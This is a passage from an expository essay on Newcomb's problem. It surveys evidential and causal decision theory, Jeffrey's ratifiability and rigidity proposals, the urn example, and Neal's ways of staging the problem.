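Evidentialists could accept these verdicts or deny that Jeffrey's rule implies them. Eells (1982) did the latter, with an argument known as the "tickle" defence. A gene that leads people to smoke presumably works through their beliefs and desires, for example by giving them a craving. A smoker who notices the craving (the "tickle") already has evidence that he carries the gene. Smoking then adds no evidence about his gene, just as it would add none if he had seen the result of a genetic test.

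To apply this to Jeffrey's figures, suppose that the craving raises the smoker's probability of having the bad gene to 0.5, and that it stays at 0.5 whether he smokes or quits. His probability of cancer is then 0.105 for both acts. Smoking has a desirability of 89.6 and quitting 85.0, so Jeffrey's rule now recommends smoking. Eells argued in this way that the rule also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, if agents know their own beliefs and desires well enough.

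The weak point is the assumption about self-knowledge. Stalnaker had already ruled it out in his letter for his smoker, who has no independent way to find out whether he has the nervous disposition that inclines people to smoke. Nozick had met the same issue in his own example, in which choosing an academic's life over an athlete's is a sign of an inherited tendency. He wrote in a note that *preferring* the academic life should be as strong a sign as choosing it. The example would work as intended only with a tendency that shows up in people's decisions but not in their preferences, and Nozick was unsure whether anyone could describe one coherently.

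The defence is plausible for many real cases, since cravings are usually easy to notice. But it depends on how the gene or predictor works, and Jeffrey's theory is supposed to apply whatever the agent believes about that. If a smoker thinks the gene affects whether he acts on his desires, his act is still evidence about the gene after he has examined all those desires, and the rule may still recommend quitting.

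### Can evidence and causation be reconciled?

Other evidentialists defended one-boxing. Paul Horwich argued that everyday decisions can't show whether evidential or causal decision theory is right, because the two normally recommend the same acts. On his view, our confidence that we should choose acts for their effects comes from cases in which the act with the best effects is also the best evidence of a good outcome. That confidence therefore only weakly supports two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where these are different acts.

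In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) argues against Lewis using one of Lewis's own ideas. Lewis held that your confidence in an outcome should normally match what you take its objective chance to be. But he made an exception for people with direct information about how a chancy process turns out, for example from a reliable crystal ball. They should base their confidence on that information instead. Price argues that in some decisions this exception amounts to recommending evidential decision theory.

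Suppose a trustworthy seer tells you that if you bet on the next toss of a fair coin, you will win. The bet doesn't influence the coin, and the chance of winning is one half. By Lewis's exception, you should nevertheless be confident that you will win if you bet. It would be odd to be confident of this and then decide whether to bet as if the odds were even. Price regards Newcomb problems as special cases of this kind, in which the extra information is conditional on what you do.

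Price concludes that we should change our view of causation. If someone's choice is still evidence for the million while they deliberate, he would say that the case involves a strange sort of causation and that they should take one box. In realistic cases he agrees with the causal theorists. Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick. His proposal also asks two-boxers to give up their starting claim, that nobody can now affect what is in the box, in just the cases where they most want to use it. *Decision and foreknowledge* defends causal decision theory against cases like the crystal ball, arguing that they pose no new threat to it, although Lewis himself thought them "much more problematic" than Newcomb's problem.

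### Two-boxing without dominance

Some two-boxers also doubt the argument that made Newcomb's problem famous. The argument's main premise is causal dominance, the principle that you should never choose an act if another would be better in every state you can't influence. Spencer and Wells argue in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that this principle is false.

In their counterexample, you must press a white or a black button with your left or right hand, and you receive what is in the box of the same colour. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A predictor who wants to frustrate you has put the money in the box she expected you not to choose. Pressing with your right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is right 90% of the time about people who use their right hand and only 50% of the time about people who use their left.

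Whichever button you press, and wherever the money is, you would get $5 more by using your right hand, so causal dominance rules out using your left. But people who use their right hand have only a 0.1 probability of getting the $100, so they average $15, while people who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells think you should use your left hand, which Jeffrey's rule also recommends.

They deny that the same reasoning supports one-boxing. Like Lewis, they attribute the one-boxers' greater winnings to the money already in front of them. The button-pressers, by contrast, all choose in a room that contains $105, so if left-handers leave with more, they must have chosen better.

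Spencer and Wells replace the dominance argument with one about guidance. They argue that you ought to choose the act that would in fact bring you the most, provided that you can know which act that is and would still know it if you chose it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking one, and deciding to take both doesn't change that. The button case doesn't meet it, because as soon as you settle on pressing one of the buttons with your right hand, you have reason to think that the money is behind the other.

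This case against Jeffrey is narrower than Nozick's. If Spencer and Wells are right, a rational person sometimes chooses an act that does worse in every state beyond the agent's influence, so recommending such an act isn't enough to refute a rule. Their objection to one-boxing applies only where the agent can know, in the way they describe, which act is better.

### What the causal theory borrows

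Causal decision theorists rejected Jeffrey's rule for choosing acts, but they kept much of his theory. Lewis's formula contains the term des(A & K), the value of doing act A when dependency hypothesis K is true. A and K together usually leave many possibilities open, as when K gives only the chances of various outcomes. Lewis calculated this value by averaging over those possibilities, using conditional probabilities as weights, as Jeffrey did.

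Joyce argues that causal decision theory cannot avoid relying on Jeffrey's theory. In its usual form, causal decision theory, like Savage's theory, lacks partition invariance. Joyce holds that any partition-invariant measure of value must have the form of Jeffrey's equation.

The two theories then differ only in the kind of supposition used to evaluate an act. Say you are undecided and think the million is as likely to be there as not. If you suppose that you *do* take one box, as though you had learned it, the probability of the million rises to 0.99. If you instead suppose what *would* happen if you took one box, the probability stays at 0.5, because taking one box would not put any money there. The same desirability equation gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both under the first kind of supposition, and 500,000 and 501,000 under the second.

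Joyce concludes, "All value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective." He agrees with the critics that Jeffrey chose the wrong perspective for evaluating acts. He doesn't think the theory works as a logic of decision, but he wants to keep its account of how a rational person's beliefs and desires fit together. On that view, Newcomb's problem refutes a rule that Jeffrey built on his theory of value, but not the theory of value itself.

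Philosophers as a whole remain divided about whether Newcomb's problem refutes even the rule. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put the problem to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, of whom 714 skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it to answer. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0% of the other 1,071 accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 30.8% gave some other answer, with respondents able to endorse more than one option. The 48 decision theorists who answered were much less evenly split, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% favouring one.

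## How did Jeffrey himself answer the objection?

Jeffrey came to agree with his critics that you should take both boxes. He first tried to reach that conclusion by slightly revising his own theory, without adding causation to it. After the revision faced counterexamples, he changed his approach, and he eventually denied that Newcomb problems are decisions at all.

Under the revision, you choose a "ratifiable" act, one you would still prefer if you assumed you had chosen it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, reports that when Jeffrey wrote "The Logic of Decision Defended" in 1981, he believed that this solved Newcomb's problem and others like it. By 1983, as he finished the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he no longer did. The book presents the new rule, but Jeffrey warns in the preface that the rule gives the right answer in "many (alas! not all)" of the troublesome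 cases. Sobel suspects that Jeffrey added the words in brackets at the last minute.

### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey's slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Once you have settled on an act, your choice is itself evidence, and it may lead you to prefer a different act.

Skyrms gave the idea a precise form. For an act A that you might settle on and any available act B, let

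U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × des(B & K)

where the states K are outside your influence. This is the causal expected utility that B would have if you learned that you were going to do A. Then A is ratifiable when U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the values are:

| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing you choose one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
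| Supposing you choose both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The probability that the million is there is 0.99 in the first row and 0.01 in the second. Under Jeffrey's 1965 rule, you compare $990,000 with $11,000, values from different rows. To test for ratifiability, you compare values within a row, where taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one. If you settled on one box, you would therefore want to switch, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

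### Can ratifiability do without causes?

This result depends on choosing the right states. Suppose we use "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" instead. Whichever act you suppose you have chosen, the prediction is right with probability 0.99, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Now only one-boxing is ratifiable. To exclude these states, we have to say that your choice influences whether the prediction is right, which is the kind of causal judgement Jeffrey wanted to avoid. Skyrms adds that anyone who has picked out the proper states can maximise causal expected utility without mentioning ratifiability.

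Jeffrey's own version used a different distinction, between deciding on an act and performing it. He applied it to two prisoners who think alike. Each serves four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each prisoner sees his own choice as a strong clue to the other's, so under Jeffrey's 1965 rule he should stay silent, because he can then expect one year instead of four.

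Suppose a prisoner has decided to confess. He is then nearly sure that the other prisoner will confess too, and if some accident kept him from carrying out his decision, he would learn nothing about the other prisoner from it. He therefore expects four years if he confesses and ten if he stays silent. If he had instead decided to stay silent, he would expect to go free if he confessed and to serve one year if he didn't. Confessing is better in both cases, so only confessing is ratifiable. This is the answer Jeffrey wanted, and he reached it without using the word "cause".

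Bas van Fraassen suggested the counterexample, in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. Even if a prisoner had decided to confess, his failure to do so would then be evidence that the other had stayed silent, and silence becomes the only ratifiable choice. Jeffrey was sure that confessing was still right. In *Decision* he cites page 20 of the 1990 printing for the rule's failure, but Sobel had already quoted the passage from page 20 of the 1983 edition, so Jeffrey conceded the counterexample in the same book that proposed the rule.

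Sobel finds van Fraassen's case far-fetched because it requires accidents such as strokes to happen to both prisoners together. He prefers his own example, in which you are in a cinema and would love some popcorn but are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You believe that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast to notice, when and only when there is some left. You also believe that you will go to the lobby only if this signal influences you. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn.

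Staying in your seat is the sensible choice. But if you decided to stay and then found yourself walking to the lobby, you would conclude that the signal had worked on you and that there was popcorn. So, given a decision to stay, going is still the better news, and staying is not ratifiable on Jeffrey's version. Staying is ratifiable on the causal definition, since a decision to stay leaves you confident that there is no popcorn. But going is ratifiable too, because a decision to go would convince you that there was popcorn, so the causal definition avoids the wrong answer here only by permitting both options.

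### Two demons

Skyrms describes a starker case of the same kind. A nice demon predicts which of two acts you will choose and arranges a reward for that act, worth 1 for the first and 2 for the second. If he is wrong, you get nothing. You are certain that he is right, and currently 90% confident that you will choose the first act. Both acts are ratifiable, since switching from either would leave you with nothing. Jeffrey's 1965 rule favours the second act, by 2 to 1. Causal expected utility favours the first, by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

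The two measures can still disagree after further deliberation. You assign zero probability to the demon being wrong. If you later raised that probability, a bettor could exploit you by getting a bet on the demon being wrong from you for nothing, then selling it back to you after the change. So the desirabilities stay at 1 and 2 until you choose. If you settle on the first act, the causal values end at 1 and 0, and the two theories still rank the acts in opposite orders.

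In one example, a mean demon punishes you for being predictable. If he has foreseen your choice, you lose 50 by doing the first act and 100 by doing the second. If he has not, you lose nothing. Whichever act you settle on, you would rather do the other, so neither is ratifiable and you cannot follow the instruction to choose a ratifiable act. The acts are equally good only if you think he is twice as likely to have predicted the first as the second. Skyrms says that someone who foresees this may as well forget about ratifiability and take the act that looks best at the moment, despite the regret it will bring.

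### Causes in a changing mind

In papers from 1988 and 1993, Jeffrey reworked ratifiability in terms of how a person's probabilities change as they deliberate. He still treated Newcomb problems as decisions in those papers, but in *Decision* he used the same approach to argue that they are not decisions.

Jeffrey began with the fact that correlation is symmetrical. If smoking is evidence of cancer, then cancer is evidence of smoking, so we can't tell from a person's probabilities at a single moment which of the two they regard as the cause. Following the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, Jeffrey looked at how the probabilities change. On his account, a person treats A as promoting B if their P(B | A) is higher than their P(B | not A) and both stay constant while P(A) varies. He called this constancy "rigidity".

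A man who thinks that smoking causes cancer might put his probability of cancer at 0.2 if he smokes and 0.05 if he quits (the figures are illustrative). As he makes up his mind to quit, his probability of smoking falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The 0.2 and the 0.05 don't change, but the probability that he smokes given that he gets cancer falls from 0.8 to about 0.31. So only the probabilities of cancer given smoking or quitting are rigid.

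According to Jeffrey, seeing yourself as facing a decision means expecting your probabilities for the rest of the world to change only because your probabilities for your own acts change. Your probabilities conditional on each act then stay fixed, and so do the acts' desirabilities. If all genuine decisions are like this, the 1965 rule needs no revision.

Jeffrey also complained that Newcomb problems come with too much information. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about each choice, and you are also 99% likely to make whichever choice he predicted. These figures are consistent only if your probability of taking both boxes is exactly 0.5, so you could not become more likely to make either choice without giving up one of the figures. This complaint is weaker than the one about rigidity, since the usual statement of the problem gives only the predictor's accuracy for each choice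 and leaves the reverse probabilities free to change.

### The urn

To show how rigidity fails, Jeffrey imagined that you and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn, replacing it afterwards. Some tickets say "2" and the rest say "1". Your ticket determines how many boxes you take, and the predictor's determines the prediction. The proportion x of "2" tickets is unknown, and at first you consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. As you deliberate, you come to favour values near one end of that range. If you lean towards taking both boxes, your probability density for x is (t + 1)xᵗ, where t starts at 0 and grows with time.

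Under this density the average value of x is (t + 1)/(t + 2), and the average value of x² is (t + 1)/(t + 3). The first is the probability that you take two boxes, and also the probability that the predictor expects you to. The second is the probability that both happen. (A note in *Decision* misprints the first as (t + 1)/(t + 3).) Dividing the second by the first gives

P(two predicted | two taken) = (t + 2)/(t + 3)

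The probability that the predictor expects two and you take one is the first average minus the second. Dividing that by 1/(t + 2), the probability that you take one, gives

P(two predicted | one taken) = (t + 1)/(t + 3)

The difference between them is 1/(t + 3). It measures how much your choice tells you about the prediction, and it shrinks as you make up your mind:

| t | Probability that you take both | des(one box) | des(both boxes) |
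|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | $666,667 | $334,333 |
| 97 | 0.990 | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| 997 | 0.999 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,997 | 0.9995 | $1,000 | $1,500 |

The difference starts at 1/3 and reaches 0.001 when t is 997. At that point the evidence for the million is worth exactly the $1,000 in the clear box, and beyond it Jeffrey's 1965 rule recommends taking both boxes. The same happens if you lean towards taking only one box. As you become sure of what is in the urn, your own ticket gives you less evidence about the predictor's.

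The exception is an urn that you know contains only one kind of ticket. Your choice and the prediction must then match, and one-boxing stays more desirable until the last moment. Jeffrey thought this made sense as a story about urns but was very hard to believe of a real predictor.

### Why these are not decisions

Jeffrey concluded that in the urn example you are predicting your choice instead of making it, so he did not present the example as a vindication of his rule, even though it ends by recommending two boxes. You are only predicting because the probability of each act given the contents of the urn stays fixed while you deliberate, and your growing confidence that you will take both boxes comes from a growing suspicion about the urn.

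Jeffrey said the same of the smoker who believes Fisher's story about a gene. Learning which gene he has would move his probability of smoking from 0.62 to 0.9 or 0.5, but never close to 1 or 0. He can't simply choose to smoke or to quit. Jeffrey wrote that the smoker isn't so much trying to make up his mind as "trying to discover how it is already made up". He thought that anyone who had repeatedly "quit" would recognise the predicament.

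Newcomb's own problem is stranger, because you can obviously take one box or both. If so, no hidden state has committed you to fixed odds of doing either. But you are also supposed to believe that a hidden state controls both your choice and the prediction. Jeffrey compared such problems to an M. C. Escher lithograph in which figures keep climbing a staircase and arrive back where they started. The staircase looks fine step by step, but it could not exist as a whole.

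Jeffrey returned to Newcomb problems in the final chapter of *Subjective Probability*, a short book that opens with a letter of farewell (see Fitelson's 2005 review).

### Evidence you make yourself

Joyce replied in 2007 that Jeffrey had misunderstood what people can believe about their own acts. He argued that your belief that you are about to take both boxes is closely tied to the immediate causes of that act. Making up your mind therefore creates evidence about what you will do, and this evidence can outweigh any correlation you knew of beforehand. Joyce concluded that you are free to believe what you like about your next act, so Newcomb's problem is a real decision and a real counterexample to Jeffrey's rule. He also thought that Jeffrey's reasons for giving up ratifiability were weak, but that valid arguments from ratifiability rely on causal decision theory as an unstated assumption.

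Jeffrey's reply is more convincing for Newcomb's problem than for the smoking case. Someone who resolves to take both boxes can do it within seconds, and statistics about other people give them little reason to doubt that they will. A resolution to quit smoking is weaker evidence that the person will quit, as Jeffrey's remark about repeated quitting suggests.

In a later talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) was less sure how much freedom of this kind a deliberating person has. He discussed a case of Andy Egan's in which you are deciding whether to shoot a king. There is a 30% chance that you have a brain lesion that would make you miss. People with the lesion shoot 70% of the time, and people without it only 10%. As you deliberate, you might keep fixed what shooting would indicate about the lesion and let your probability of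 shooting take any value. Or you might keep the 70% and 10% rates fixed, in which case your probability of shooting must stay between them.

Joyce leaned towards the second approach but admitted he had no principled argument against the first. Jeffrey took the second approach to Fisher's smoker, but Joyce did not infer from it that there is nothing to decide. He held that you should deliberate until shooting and refraining look equally good, which happens when the probability you assign to having the lesion reaches one half, and that you may then do either.

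The first approach creates a problem for Jeffrey's test of causation. In Newcomb's problem, it keeps the probability of the million at 0.99 given that you take one box and 0.01 given that you take both, however your plans change. Because these conditional probabilities are rigid, Jeffrey's test implies that you are treating one-boxing as something that promotes getting the million, even though you know it doesn't.

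### Could someone stage it?

Jeffrey thought the weirdest part of Fisher's story was the idea that we might have such information about what moves us. An unscrupulous organiser could supply it by following Neal's plan for staging Newcomb's problem. The organiser would sort people into categories using ordinary facts such as age, education and place of birth. He would then use faked evidence to convince a sample of them that they faced a predictor of a certain accuracy, and record their choices. If the results did not support that accuracy, he would try again with a lower figure until the claim matched the results. He could then truthfully tell later participants how accurate he was.

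In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always expects the more common choice in each group, he predicts correctly for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If he instead predicts one-boxing for about one in seven members of the larger group, he can predict correctly for 77% of each. That accuracy is far above the 50.05% at which Jeffrey's rule starts to recommend taking one box.

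These proportions are invented. The nearest thing to real data comes from an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. There was no such program, but the experimenters found afterwards that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule to fit the same 40 people.

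He also describes an "impersonal" version in which everyone gets the same prediction. Suppose that either 80% or 20% of adults in Toronto would take one box, and that you, a typical Torontonian, think the two equally likely. The organiser knows which it is and puts the million in every opaque box if one-boxers are the majority. Your choice is evidence about the majority, so under Jeffrey's rule taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so the two-boxers always get $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

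This is Jeffrey's urn with only two possible mixtures of tickets. On his account, you would have to regard your choice as a draw with a probability of at most 0.8 either way, and conclude that it was not up to you. That is hard to accept, because the 80% describes how many Torontonians choose each way and gives you no reason to think that you can't pick up both boxes.

In another of Neal's scenarios, the participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, and the two groups differ in religion, reading, diet and much else. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but you have no idea whether the predictor relies on church membership, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that you would take both boxes if you knew which of these connected your choice to the prediction, and that you should therefore take both even without knowing.

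For any of these to be a true Newcomb problem, the predictor's accuracy must apply to you in particular, whatever you know about yourself. Neal shows that this can hold, for example when people don't know which category they are in. But he considers private knowledge the biggest threat to it, including knowledge of how your deliberation is going. If you think of an unusual argument for taking both boxes, you may doubt that someone who knows only your category could have foreseen your choice. If your choice then stops being evidence of what was predicted, Jeffrey's rule also recommends taking both boxes. If it remains good evidence until you reach for the boxes, the rule still recommends taking one, and you still have a choice to make.
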